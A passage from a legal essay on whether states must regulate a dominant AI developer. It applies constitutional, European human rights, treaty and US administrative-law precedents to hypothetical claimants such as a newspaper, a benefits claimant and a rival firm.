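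Iben (2021), in *Staatlicher Schutz vor Meinungsrobotern*, considers automated accounts that pose as people in online political debates. He finds that the state has a duty to protect users, though the evidence that bots change opinions is uncertain, and emphasises transparency and media literacy as remedies. A similar case about AI-generated persuasion would support labelling rules much more readily than an order to break up Developer A.

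Kroemer (2024) goes further in *Drittwirkung der Grundrechte* and would bind powerful private bodies directly to fundamental rights. He considers indirect effect inadequate because it leaves civil judges wide discretion and works only through existing private law. His typical case is a dominant provider that people depend on and cannot avoid. Under his proposal, the newspaper could assert its rights directly against Developer A, but only after proving that it had no real alternative, which is already the weakest part of its claim.

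In *Von den Medien zu den Plattformen*, Saxer (2023) fears that platforms will use AI to narrow public debate, either on their own initiative or under political pressure. A law passed to fulfil a duty to protect could give officials a new way to apply that pressure, which is why the German broadcasting cases require supervisors to be independent of the government.

### Constitutions that address private power in their text

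South Africa's 1996 constitution explicitly states a duty to protect, whereas German judges had to develop theirs from rights written in general terms. Section 7(2) requires the state to "respect, protect, promote and fulfil" the rights the constitution lists. Section 8(2) also applies those rights to private persons and companies where the nature of the right, and of the duty it would impose, makes this suitable. A South African newspaper could therefore argue that freedom of expression binds Developer A directly. A court would probably find it easier to forbid retaliation for critical reporting than to impose a general obligation to supply AI.

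South African courts can also enforce the state's duty against parliament, as the Constitutional Court did in *Glenister* (2011). Parliament had abolished the Scorpions, an anti-corruption unit within the prosecution service, and created a replacement inside the police. Hugh Glenister, a businessman, challenged the move. The Court held, by five votes to four, that section 7(2) obliges the state to maintain an adequately independent anti-corruption body because corruption threatens people's rights. It found the new unit too exposed to political influence. The Court gave parliament 18 months to correct the law, and in 2014 it struck out parts of the amended version.

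*Glenister* is the best precedent for arguing that a constitution requires an independent AI regulator. The Court found a duty to create an independent anti-corruption unit even though South Africa's constitution doesn't mention one. But the majority relied heavily on treaties in which the country had promised to establish such bodies. A claimant seeking an AI regulator would need to point to a comparable commitment and to show that Developer A's power threatens rights as clearly as corruption does.

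India's constitution addresses economic power more directly. Article 39(c) directs the state to keep the economy from concentrating wealth and productive assets in ways that harm the public. Article 37 bars courts from enforcing this principle, but under Article 31C they may not strike down a law that gives effect to it on the ground that the law violates equality or certain freedoms, including the freedom to carry on a business. India's Supreme Court confirmed in 2024 that this protection remains in force. The rival company could not use Article 39(c) to force a law on access to AI models, but the government might use it to defend such a law against a challenge by Developer A.

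Under Article XII, section 19 of the 1987 Philippine constitution, the state "shall regulate or prohibit monopolies when the public interest so requires". The section also bans combinations in restraint of trade and unfair competition. Courts enforce it. In *Tatad v. Secretary of Energy* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law deregulating the oil industry because its tariff and storage rules favoured three established companies over new competitors. Congress passed a revised law the next year. When a congressman argued that the new law ended price controls too early and left the same three companies dominant, the Court treated the timing as a policy question for Congress.

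The rival company could rely on *Tatad* if Congress passed a licensing law that required every AI developer to own a large data centre, since such a rule would protect Developer A from smaller competitors. The rival's case would be weaker if Congress did nothing, because the words "when the public interest so requires" call for a judgment, and the later case suggests that the Court would leave that judgment to Congress.

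### The objection that judges end up making policy

Two judges dissented from the 1975 abortion judgment, objecting that the majority had turned a right meant to restrain the state into an obligation to punish. This history matters for proposals to constrain AI companies through the duty to protect, because the Court first used that duty to overturn a liberal reform that an elected parliament had passed. Ernst-Wolfgang Böckenförde, a constitutional scholar who later served on the Court, argued more generally that if rights are values that apply to all law, almost any political dispute becomes a constitutional one, and judges have the last word.

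The usual answer is that the Court defers to the legislature, as it did in the climate case. Judges who intervene only when protection is absent or plainly inadequate take few decisions away from parliament. But a duty that easy to satisfy does little to constrain Developer A. In broadcasting, where the duty has had real consequences, the judges even decided whether specialised channels should count towards an ownership limit. In 1993 the Court issued its own temporary rules on abortion counselling. The objection is therefore strongest where the duty has had real effect, and supporters of a duty find those cases the most encouraging.

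The objection has less force against horizontal effect, because a judge who tells Developer A to give the newspaper reasons and a hearing decides one dispute under existing private law. Parliament can still pass a statute that balances the parties' interests differently, within constitutional limits. The 1981 broadcasting judgment also took power from Saarland's government, which had been able to grant or refuse licences as it pleased, and required the elected parliament to write the rules.

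## Looking for a duty to protect in human rights treaties

In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights decided *E. and Others v. United Kingdom*, a case much like *DeShaney*, and reached the opposite result. Social workers in Scotland had failed to check whether a man convicted of sexually abusing two children had moved back in with their family, and the Court held that the state had breached its duty to protect the children. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, and people in any of them can complain to the Court once they have exhausted the remedies at home. If Developer A's country is one of the 46, its government has some duties to protect people from private harm, but the complainants have to show that those duties extend to what Developer A did.

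### How a state comes to answer for a company

Nobody can sue Developer A itself in the European Court of Human Rights. The Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of a handbook on human rights and AI, explains that the European Convention on Human Rights does not directly bind businesses unless they carry out a public function. But a state can be liable if it acquiesces in a company's abuses or fails to regulate an industry properly. In *Blum*, the US Supreme Court held that acquiescence was not enough, because the Court was deciding whether a private decision counted as the state's. The European Court asks whether the state failed in a duty of its own, which it calls a positive obligation.

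In *Fadeyeva v. Russia* (2005), the Court found that Russia had breached Nadezhda Fadeyeva's right to respect for her home and private life. She lived close to a privatised steel plant whose pollution exceeded Russia's own safety limits. The authorities knew about the pollution and had the power to regulate the plant or rehouse her, but did neither effectively. The Court based its finding on that failure and did not treat the plant's emissions as the government's.

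A claimant has to prove that the authorities knew or ought to have known of the risk. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and killed his father. The Court required proof of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person, and the family lost because the police had never had enough evidence of one. Under the "ought to have known" standard, a government that ignores obvious warnings about AI can still be liable, but officials do not have to foresee every misuse of a new model.

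The claimant must also identify something the state could reasonably have done. American plaintiffs who blamed the government for climate change lost partly because an injunction might not have prevented the harm. The Strasbourg test is easier to meet. According to the Council of Europe, it is enough that the authorities failed to take an available measure with a "real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm". But Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that a state may escape liability even for harm it foresaw and could have prevented, if the measure would have damaged other important interests. For example, ordering Developer A to serve every customer might prevent unfair cut-offs, but it could also stop the company from excluding criminals.

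Finally, the Court gives states some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in choosing how to meet an obligation. According to the handbook, this margin is generally wide for business regulation but narrower where the threat is serious or touches an intimate part of someone's life. If a few people bear a heavy burden for everyone else's benefit, the state must justify this with "detailed and rigorous data". The benefits claimant could rely on that requirement if the agency defended a model that saved money overall but wrongly refused a small group. The newspaper's loss of a software service is a much weaker reason to narrow the margin.

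### What companies keep secret

According to the handbook, states have an obligation to protect people through effective regulation, oversight and mandatory human rights due diligence, which requires companies to look for and address the harm they might cause. This is firmer than the case law supports. The judgments behind it concern polluters, hospitals, schools and employers, and they usually leave the choice of measures to the state.

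One of them closely resembles the problem of Developer A's in-house model. In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the applicants had suffered lasting damage to their health after working as divers for companies in the North Sea oil industry. Divers rely on decompression tables, which set how slowly they must return to normal pressure. The companies used different tables and treated them as business secrets, so divers could not tell whether an employer was trading safety for speed. The Court found that Norway had breached the divers' right to respect for private life by failing to ensure that they received this information.

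If Developer A's staff knew that the in-house model could disable hospital computers, *Vilnes* would support a government duty to obtain that information and warn those at risk, but not a duty to publish everything about the model, especially details that would help an attacker. The divers in *Vilnes* themselves faced a specific physical danger, so the case is much harder to apply to a general worry that Developer A might become too powerful.

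The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, another part of the handbook, cites the Court's remark that a state claiming a pioneer role in new technology bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. The Court made the remark about the United Kingdom's own practice of keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people who had not been convicted. Applying it to a government that merely hosts a leading private developer would extend it considerably.

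### A duty to regulate a risk that everyone shares

*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) is the best authority for a duty to act against a diffuse risk. An association of more than 2,000 older women and four of its members argued that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The Court agreed by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life. Under the judgment, a state must adopt and actually apply rules that can reduce the existing and possibly irreversible future effects of climate change.

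The judges gave states a narrow margin of appreciation over whether to set adequate goals and a much wider one over how to reach them. Switzerland still failed because it had not quantified its remaining emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise, and had cut emissions by only about 11% by 2020, missing its own target of 20%.

A similar argument about AI would be that no single company causes the whole risk, the harm may be irreversible by the time anyone can prove it, and only governments can regulate the industry. A state that set no safety goals for advanced models would then breach its duty to protect, while a state with a serious programme could choose its own methods. This argument would fit Cotra's concern that governments might act too late.

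The Court could measure Switzerland's failure against decades of international climate science, the goals of the Paris Agreement and Switzerland's own figures. Private power over AI has no comparable standard, which weakens the argument, and the same problem arose with the German climate ruling. The judges also stressed that climate change was unlike the environmental cases they had decided before. Judge Eicke, the only dissenter on the main point, thought that even for climate change his colleagues had gone beyond what interpretation of the Convention allows.

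Standing is another obstacle. The four women could not sue as individuals, because the Court requires intense personal exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection. It let the association sue for reasons specific to climate change, including the burden on future generations. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), about toxic waste dumped and burned around Naples, the Court refused to give associations the same standing. The judgment is more helpful on uncertainty, because it held that Italy could not excuse its inaction by pointing out that nobody knew the pollution's precise effect on each resident's health. But those residents were personally exposed, since they lived in a contaminated area. The newspaper can show that Developer A's decision affected it personally, whereas the Court would probably not hear a complaint from a campaign group worried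 about the in-house model.

### The channel that had a licence but no frequencies

The European Court of Human Rights' strongest precedent on concentrated private power is *Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy* (2012). In July 1999 the Italian authorities licensed Centro Europa 7, a private company, to run a national television channel. The licence entitled it to three frequencies covering 80% of the country, but the government did not assign them because established channels were still using them.

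Some of those channels exceeded a 1997 law's limits on television concentration. They were supposed to move to satellite or cable and free their frequencies for newcomers. One was Retequattro, part of the Mediaset group. Voorhoof (2012), in *Case Centro Europa 7 S.r.l. and Di Stefano v. Italy*, notes that Mediaset belonged to the family of Silvio Berlusconi, the prime minister. Italy's Constitutional Court set a deadline of 31 December 2003 for the move, but new legislation let the channels stay. In 2008 the European Court of Justice found that this legislation favoured the incumbents without any time limit. Centro Europa 7 could broadcast only from 30 June 2009, on a single channel, almost ten years after it received its licence.

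The company took its case to Strasbourg and won by sixteen votes to one on freedom of expression. The judges reasoned that pluralism requires newcomers to have effective access to the market, so that programmes reflect the variety of opinions in society. Several channels and a theoretical chance to enter are not enough. A powerful economic or political group that can dominate audiovisual media and pressure broadcasters undermines freedom of expression. The state therefore has a positive obligation to create a legal framework to "guarantee effective pluralism". The Court considered this especially desirable in a market that two groups controlled.

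Italy had failed to do this. Its laws were so vague that the company could not foresee when it would get its frequencies. The authorities had ignored their own deadlines, and the company had no effective way to make them comply. The Court also found that Italy had violated the company's right to property, because the company had legitimately expected to be able to use its licence.

Centro Europa 7 claimed nearly €2.18 billion. An Italian court had already awarded it about €1 million. The Strasbourg judges thought this was too little, but they could not calculate what an untested business would have earned. They awarded €10 million for all the damage, by nine votes to eight. Several of the dissenters wanted an expert valuation first, while two thought the Italian award should have ended the matter.

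The judgment clearly establishes a duty to prevent private domination of broadcasting, as the German broadcasting judgments had done under Germany's constitution. It gives less guidance about what a state must do to a dominant company. Italy's government controlled the frequencies and had promised them to Centro Europa 7, and the breach consisted of vague laws and missed deadlines. The Open Society Justice Initiative, which intervened in the case, had urged the Court to consider ordering general reforms of Italian broadcasting, but the Court ordered Italy only to pay money. Someone who wants a government to break up Developer A will not find that remedy in this judgment.

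The rival company would struggle to rely on the case, even though it too wants to enter a market that others dominate. The European Court of Human Rights repeated that the right to property covers existing possessions and some legitimate expectations, but not income that a company merely hopes to earn. Centro Europa 7 held a licence, but nobody has promised the rival the use of Developer A's in-house model.

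A state's duty to guarantee pluralism can also justify taking a broadcaster off the air. In *NIT S.R.L. v. Moldova* (2022), the Court accepted that Moldova could revoke the licence of a television channel sympathetic to the opposition, after the channel had repeatedly broken rules on political balance in its news. Those rules served pluralism, and the channel had other ways to publish its programmes. A government that required AI assistants to give balanced political answers could cite the same reasoning against a developer whose model produced answers critical of the government.

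### A shopping centre, a satellite dish and a newspaper under attack

*Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003) is the main obstacle for the newspaper. The centre of Washington, a new town in north-east England, is a shopping mall. A public development corporation built it and later sold it to a private company. In 1998 Mary Appleby and other residents wanted to collect signatures there against a plan to build on a public playing field. The owner refused, saying it stayed neutral on political and religious issues.

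The residents argued that the state should have guaranteed them access to what was in effect their town centre. The Court rejected their claim by six votes to one. It said that a positive obligation might arise if a ban on access prevented "any effective exercise" of free expression or destroyed the essence of the right. It gave the example of a town wholly controlled by a private body, and discussed *Marsh v. Alabama*, the American case about the company-owned town of Chickasaw. But Appleby's group could still campaign in the old town centre, go from door to door, write to the local press and campaign inside individual shops that allowed it, as one shop had.

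The newspaper loses under that test because, although Developer A has made its work slower or more expensive, it can still publish, and four other companies sell access to models. It might win if all the suppliers excluded it and no newspaper could survive without AI. Judge Maruste, who dissented, thought public authorities kept some responsibility for a space they had planned and built before selling it. His approach would help the newspaper only if Developer A's service had been created with public money.

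The Court was more generous in *Khurshid Mustafa and Tarzibachi v. Sweden* (2008). An Iraqi family in a Stockholm suburb used a satellite dish to watch programmes in Arabic and Farsi. Their lease banned outdoor aerials, and a Swedish court allowed the landlord to evict them when they refused to take the dish down. The Strasbourg Court held that Sweden had violated the family's freedom to receive information. The landlord was private, but a Swedish court had enforced the lease. Foreign newspapers and radio were also no real substitute for the television programmes.

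This suggests that the newspaper would do better to first sue Developer A under its contract and argue that the judge must take free expression into account. If the judge upholds the cut-off without considering that argument, the newspaper can complain to Strasbourg about that decision rather than about parliament's failure to pass a law. It would still need to show that the other suppliers' models are poor substitutes, as it must under the German stadium test.

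In *Özgür Gündem v. Turkey* (2000), the Court did find that a state had failed to protect a newspaper from private parties. Attackers had killed and assaulted journalists and distributors of the pro-Kurdish daily, and the government had done almost nothing when the paper asked for protection. The case shows that the duty can protect the press, but a government has far fewer excuses for failing to act against murder and arson than for staying out of a dispute over software.

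### How far AI resembles television

Whether the reasoning in *Centro Europa 7* applies to AI depends partly on scarcity. Only a limited number of analogue channels could broadcast at once, and the Italian state chose them. No government allocates the right to sell access to a model. Chips and computing capacity are scarce, but private firms control most of them. The analogy would be strong if the state rationed something that every developer needed. Suppose a government licensed the rival company to build a data centre, then kept it waiting ten years for electricity while temporary laws reserved the grid connections for Developer A. The rival could make almost the same complaint as Centro Europa 7.

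The Court also treated television differently from print because it thought that sound and images had a more immediate and powerful effect, and that people were especially open to them at home. An AI assistant also reaches people in private, and it can answer their objections one by one. A regulator can watch a television channel, but it cannot easily see what an assistant is telling millions of users. This supports a duty to make developers open to inspection, even if nobody has shown that they are misleading anyone. Lawyers were already looking beyond broadcasting in 2012, when a post on Inforrm, a media law blog, described the Court's warning about dominance as also relevant to the few groups that owned most British newspapers.

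Influence on opinion is a separate question from reach. Suppose an experiment found that a chatbot could shift people's political views by covertly arguing against those views for several weeks. That would show that AI can change minds, but not that any developer has power over public opinion. Because the researchers would have chosen the persuasive task, the experiment would not show whether companies instruct their models to persuade users. And if competing models were similarly persuasive, a developer would gain no special power from its own model's persuasiveness, because users would hear other arguments elsewhere.

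Even a small effect could decide a very close referendum. In an invented example, 40% of voters use Developer A's assistant, and it shifts each of them by 1 point in the same direction. If opponents do not respond, the average shift across the electorate is 0.4 points. This possibility is a good reason to check assistants for hidden political bias before elections, but it falls well short of the dominance that worried the judges in *Centro Europa 7*.

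The biggest weakness in the analogy with Italian television is that people can use several AI assistants on the same day. Italian viewers had few national channels, and a new broadcaster without a frequency had no comparable way to reach them. The analogy would be stronger if most phones came with the same assistant built in and few people ever changed it, because the Court considers effective access as well as the number of companies.

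### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A treaty written for AI might have settled some of these questions. The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September of that year. Article 3(1)(a) requires states to apply the treaty to AI activities by public authorities and by private actors working on their behalf. Article 3(1)(b) covers all other private actors and requires each state to "address risks and impacts" from their AI activities, either by applying the treaty's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

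Early drafts of the treaty went further. Stoyanova writes that a draft published in June 2022 covered AI activities by both public and private actors and gave individuals specific rights, such as access to records and review by a human. Both features had disappeared by July 2023. The negotiations were confidential, so it is hard to prove who wanted the change, but Stoyanova reports criticism that the involvement of states such as the US diluted the safeguards. According to the treaty's explanatory report, a state may not need new legislation, since administrative and voluntary measures can be enough.

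Stoyanova still argues that Article 3(1)(b) imposes positive obligations on states to regulate private actors. The word "shall" supports that reading. A state that did nothing about private AI would clearly be in breach, but one that persuaded Developer A to sign a voluntary code could argue that it had complied. Stoyanova also doubts that the treaty makes existing human rights duties much more specific, although that was one of the original reasons for writing the treaty.

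The treaty would help the claimant most. The benefits agency is a public authority, and Developer A may be acting on its behalf. Under Articles 14 and 15, people whose rights an AI system significantly affects should have effective procedural safeguards, a way to complain and enough information to contest a decision. The newspaper could point to Article 5, which requires measures that seek to protect people's "fair access to and participation in public debate". The treaty would not help the rival, because it contains no rules on competition.

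The treaty may not cover the in-house model. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Developer A would say that this exclusion covers a model it has never released. The government could reply that the company's own staff already use the model, or that testing it creates dangers for outsiders. The treaty also excludes national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, so some of the uses that concern Cotra most would fall outside it.

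The treaty is not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, and none of its member states has signed separately. Unless that changes, the three members will have to come from other signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. A Council of Europe leaflet prematurely describes "a global framework in place".

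States have already chosen different ways to deal with companies. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Norway will apply the treaty's principles to private actors, while Ukraine will take other appropriate measures. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. Even after the treaty enters into force, the newspaper could not use it to sue in Strasbourg. Governments will report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. Each government must also set up an independent oversight body. This may be the treaty's most useful provision for complainants, if the body has enough staff and powers.

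### Duties under United Nations standards

Countries outside Europe have similar formal obligations. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, requires states to respect and ensure the rights it lists. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, advised in 2011 that states should prevent "undue media dominance or concentration" by private groups where this may harm a diversity of sources and views. The Committee's advice is influential but not binding, and treating an AI developer as a media group would require a further argument.

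The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main provisions were not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts. It has also not accepted the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Committee. Jessica Gonzales, who lost in the Supreme Court in *Castle Rock*, took her case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Relying on a regional declaration of rights, the Commission found in 2011 that the United States had failed to protect her and her daughters. It could recommend compensation and reform but not order them. An American newspaper that complained about Developer A could hope for a similar result at best, and its case would be far weaker.

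The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights address companies most directly. John Ruggie drafted them as the UN's special representative on the subject, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them unanimously in 2011. They rest on a state duty to protect people from abuses by business, a corporate responsibility to respect human rights, and access to remedies for victims. Under Principle 5, states should adequately oversee companies they contract with for services that may affect human rights. This principle closely fits the benefits agency, which could require Developer A to test the model for errors, keep records and help correct wrong decisions.

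The Principles are not binding, so a government that ignored Principle 5 would not break the law for that reason alone. Their introduction says that they create no new obligations in international law, and their statement that states must protect people from business abuses describes duties in existing treaties. But the Principles have shaped European standards, including a 2016 recommendation by the Council of Europe's governments that the handbook relies on, and judges may consult such documents when deciding what a state could reasonably have done. The claimant's lawyers could draw on Principle 5 by writing to the agency about the model's errors and asking what oversight it has required. If the agency then did nothing, the lawyers would have written proof that it knew of the problem.

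## Making an agency act when a statute tells it to

Constitutions and treaties offer the rival company little help. Its best basis for claiming that the government has a duty may be an ordinary statute that tells a competition agency to act. American competition statutes contain such instructions in strong language, but agencies have kept their enforcement discretion, the freedom to decide whether to pursue a violation.

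### Reading a statute for a duty

"May" usually gives an agency a choice and "shall" usually removes it, but the officers in *Castle Rock* kept their discretion even though Colorado law said they "shall arrest". Whether an agency must act also depends on whether the law requires a particular act or only a general result, whether it sets a deadline, and whether it names someone who can demand that the agency act.

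The U.S. Supreme Court decided *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), usually called *SUWA*, on the difference between an act and a result. A federal statute said that the Bureau of Land Management "shall continue to manage" certain wild lands so that they stayed suitable for protection as wilderness. Environmental groups sued, complaining that the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage the lands. They relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, which allows courts to compel action that an agency has unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed.

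The Court ruled unanimously against the groups. Justice Scalia accepted that the goal was mandatory, but the statute let the bureau choose how to reach it. A court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires, such as issuing a rule or deciding an application. He reasoned that if judges could order an agency to comply with a broad goal, they would also have to decide whether it had complied, and would end up managing its daily work.

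A deadline makes a breach easy to see. Scalia's example was a 1996 telecommunications law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write rules on how competing phone networks connect. If the agency had missed the deadline, a court could have ordered it to issue the rules promptly but could not have dictated their content.

If Congress were drafting a clause on access to AI models, the choice of wording would matter a great deal:

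| Invented wording | What a court could probably order |
|---|---|
| The agency may investigate refusals of access. | Nothing |
| The agency shall promote fair access. | Nothing, because this is a general aim |
| The agency shall issue rules on access within 180 days. | Rules by a certain date, with the content left to the agency |
| When a customer complains of a refusal, the agency shall decide the complaint within 120 days, and the customer may ask a court to review the decision. | A decision on that complaint, and a new one if the first was unlawful |

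The last version resembles federal campaign finance law. If the Federal Election Commission dismisses a complaint or fails to act on it within 120 days, the complainant can ask a court to declare the dismissal or inaction unlawful and give the agency 30 days to comply. If the agency still does nothing, the complainant can sue the alleged violator directly. Judges have disagreed about whether even this law covers dismissals that the agency attributes to its enforcement discretion.

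Welfare laws commonly require an agency to decide each person's claim, so the benefits claimant often has a statute of this stronger type. The rival has to rely on much older and more general wording.

### Two antitrust laws that sound mandatory

Section 4 of the Sherman Act of 1890, codified as *Jurisdiction of courts; duty of United States attorneys; procedure* (2023), makes it "the duty of the several United States attorneys" to bring proceedings to prevent and restrain violations. US attorneys are the federal government's lawyers in each district. The section names the officials and the act they must perform, so at first sight it passes most of the tests above.

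Section 4 of the Sherman Act makes it the duty of United States attorneys to sue to stop violations, but they act "under the direction of the Attorney General", who can tell them not to sue. The section sets no deadline and gives complainants no role. In *Minnesota v. Northern Securities* (1904), the Supreme Court read it as reserving such suits to the federal government, so that enforcement would follow a uniform plan across the country. On that reading, the section is more about who may bring these cases than about requiring a case for every violation.

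Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act gives a similar impression. In the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it says the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is "empowered and directed" to prevent unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices. "Directed" must add something to "empowered", and the rival could fairly argue that Congress did not mean the FTC's job to be optional. After *SUWA*, though, a direction to prevent unfair competition looks much like a direction to keep land suitable for wilderness.

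The next part of the section is more specific. The FTC "shall issue" a complaint, the document that opens a formal case, if it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law and if it appears to the FTC that a case would be in the public interest. Both conditions depend on the FTC's own judgment, so if it doubts that pursuing Developer A would be in the public interest, this wording does not require it to issue a complaint.

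The same section shows that Congress knew how to write a firmer duty. A company under an FTC order can ask the agency to reopen the order because the law or the facts have changed, and the FTC must rule on the request within 120 days. The company can also challenge a new order in a federal appeals court. Section 5 gives neither right to the people who complained about the company, such as a rival that had asked the FTC for an order against Developer A.

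### Why courts presume that an agency may decline

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court established a general presumption that agencies have discretion over whether to enforce the law. Death row prisoners in Oklahoma and Texas had petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about the states' lethal injection drugs. The agency had approved the drugs for medical treatment but not for executions, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff might cause a slow and painful death. The FDA doubted that it had authority over executions and said it would decline to act even if it did. An appeals court found the refusal irrational, but the Supreme Court reversed, and all nine justices agreed with the result.

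Justice Rehnquist, who wrote *DeShaney* four years later, held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. He reasoned that an agency has to consider its chance of winning, its priorities and its staffing, and knows more about these than a judge does. He added that a refusal usually does not coerce anyone and resembles a prosecutor's decision not to bring charges. The drug statute said that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but he did not read this as a command to prosecute every violator, because ordinary criminal statutes use the same wording.

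Congress can override the presumption by giving an agency guidelines to follow. Rehnquist's example was a labour law that the Court had considered in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975). The law required the Secretary of Labor to investigate when a union member complained about a union election, and to sue if the investigation found probable cause to believe that a violation had occurred. Section 5 of the FTC Act also uses the word "shall", but it includes a public-interest condition that the labour law lacked.

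In a footnote, Rehnquist also left room for a claim of abdication, where an agency has "consciously and expressly adopted a general policy" so extreme that it abandons its statutory responsibilities. He cited *Adams v. Richardson* (1973), in which an appeals court upheld an order requiring the federal education department to begin enforcing civil rights law against segregated colleges that received public money. Rehnquist left open whether courts can review abdication, noting only that the statute might allow it. He treated an agency's refusal to act based solely on its belief that it lacks jurisdiction the same way.

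Justice Brennan agreed with the majority on the understanding that these questions remained open, and added that the presumption would not protect an agency that dropped a case for a bribe. *Reviewing Agency Inaction after Heckler v. Chaney* (Sunstein, 1985) likewise identifies several legitimate grounds on which courts may still examine a failure to enforce the law or issue regulations.

Justice Marshall accepted the result but rejected the presumption. He would have reviewed refusals like any other agency decision, while deferring to an agency that was choosing how to spend limited resources. He also disputed the idea that only government action can threaten people's liberty, since Congress created many agencies because government inaction had left people exposed to harm. His criticism is persuasive. Rehnquist's argument about resources supports deferring when an agency says it has more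 urgent cases, but it gives courts little reason to refuse even to hear a claim that the agency misread its statute.

### From a petition to a court order

A complainant in the United States starts by asking the agency either to enforce the law against a particular company or to make a rule regulating a whole class of conduct. The choice affects the rest of the process. *Heckler* covered only requests for enforcement, as the Court noted.

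The agency may then refuse or not respond. Under *SUWA*, a denial is itself a decision, whereas silence is a failure to act that a court can remedy only if the law required the action. So a delay cannot be unreasonable if the agency never had to act. Agencies generally have to respond to a petition for a rule within a reasonable time, but courts often tolerate delays of several years when an agency has competing priorities.

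A complainant in court must then establish standing by showing a concrete injury that the agency's conduct caused and that a court order could remedy. *United States v. Texas* (2023) made standing much harder to establish in enforcement cases. Federal immigration statutes said that officials "shall" detain certain non-citizens, but the Department of Homeland Security told its officers to prioritize suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and recent arrivals. Texas and Louisiana sued, citing the resulting costs to their prisons and public services.

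The states lost eight to one. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, relied on a 1973 decision that a mother could not sue to make prosecutors charge a father who had failed to pay child support. He reasoned that neither a person nor a state normally has a legal interest in whether the government arrests or prosecutes someone else. Three other justices thought the states lacked standing because the lower courts had no power to grant an order that would help the states.

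Kavanaugh allowed that the outcome might be different if Congress had specifically authorised such suits, if officials had selected their targets in a discriminatory way, or if the government had "wholly abandoned" its statutory responsibilities. The last exception resembles the one for abdication in *Heckler*, and the Court again did not need to apply it.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) shows that a petition for a rule can succeed. In 1999, private organisations asked the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from cars that, in its judgment, contributes to pollution likely to endanger public health or welfare. The EPA refused in 2003, partly because it believed it had no authority over greenhouse gases and partly because it preferred other ways of dealing with climate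 change.

The Supreme Court ruled against the EPA by five votes to four. Massachusetts had standing because rising seas were taking its coastal land, and the majority thought a state deserved "special solicitude" when it sought to protect its territory. The Court distinguished *Heckler* because refusals to make rules are less frequent than refusals to enforce, more often involve questions of law, and require a public explanation. Courts can therefore review refusals to make rules, though very deferentially.

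The EPA lost because it had based its decision on its views about foreign policy and voluntary programmes, rather than on the statute's test of whether the gases endangered people. The Court told it to base its decision on the statute but did not order it to regulate. In December 2009, ten years after the petition, the EPA found that the gases were dangerous; a developer of frontier AI models could become a very different company in that time.

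### The rival goes to the FTC

Suppose the rival writes to the FTC arguing that Developer A's refusal to sell access to the in-house model is an unfair method of competition. Anyone may send the FTC such a complaint, but under the agency's rules the sender does not become a party to any case that follows. Under those rules, the FTC also does not act in purely private disputes. In *FTC v. Klesner* (1929), which involved a quarrel between two sellers of window shades in Washington, the Supreme Court held that the FTC should have dropped its case because the public interest in it was too small. The rival should therefore emphasise harm to customers and competition more than its own lost sales.

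If the FTC refuses to investigate, it may owe the rival a short explanation. The Administrative Procedure Act requires one when an agency denies certain written requests, and Marshall thought in *Heckler* that the FDA might well have had to give one. But the requirement probably does not cover every letter asking the FTC to investigate.

If the FTC never replies, the rival will probably lose under *SUWA*, because no statute required the agency to open a case. If the FTC declines because its lawyers are busy with more serious violations, *Heckler* protects that decision. The rival must also overcome *United States v. Texas*. It can show that it is losing business, but the FTC would argue that a competitor has no legal interest in having the government pursue Developer A, and that an investigation might end without giving anyone access to the model. The FTC could also argue that the rival can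 sue Developer A directly under antitrust law, and the Administrative Procedure Act allows review only when there is no other adequate remedy in court.

The rival would have a better chance if the FTC gave a purely legal reason, for instance that section 5 could never apply to an unreleased model. *Heckler* left open whether courts can review a refusal based solely on lack of jurisdiction. If a judge did review it and found the FTC mistaken about the law, the judge would probably order the FTC to reconsider the complaint. The FTC could then decline again, saying it had more urgent work.

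A petition for a rule on access to advanced models would avoid *Heckler*, but the FTC could reject the rival's petition on the ground that it lacks the power to make such a rule. It could cite a 2024 decision in which a federal court in Texas struck down an FTC rule against most agreements that stop workers from joining competitors, holding that Congress had not given the agency power to make binding rules on unfair methods of competition. A court could review the FTC's reason, as the Supreme Court reviewed the EPA's, but if it agreed that the FTC lacked the power, the petition would fail unless Congress changed the law.

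An abdication claim would need very different facts. If the FTC announced that it would never apply competition law to AI developers, the rival could rely on the exceptions left open in 1985 and 2023. A run of unanswered complaints would be much weaker evidence, because an overworked agency might also leave complaints unanswered.

### An inquiry that began without a duty

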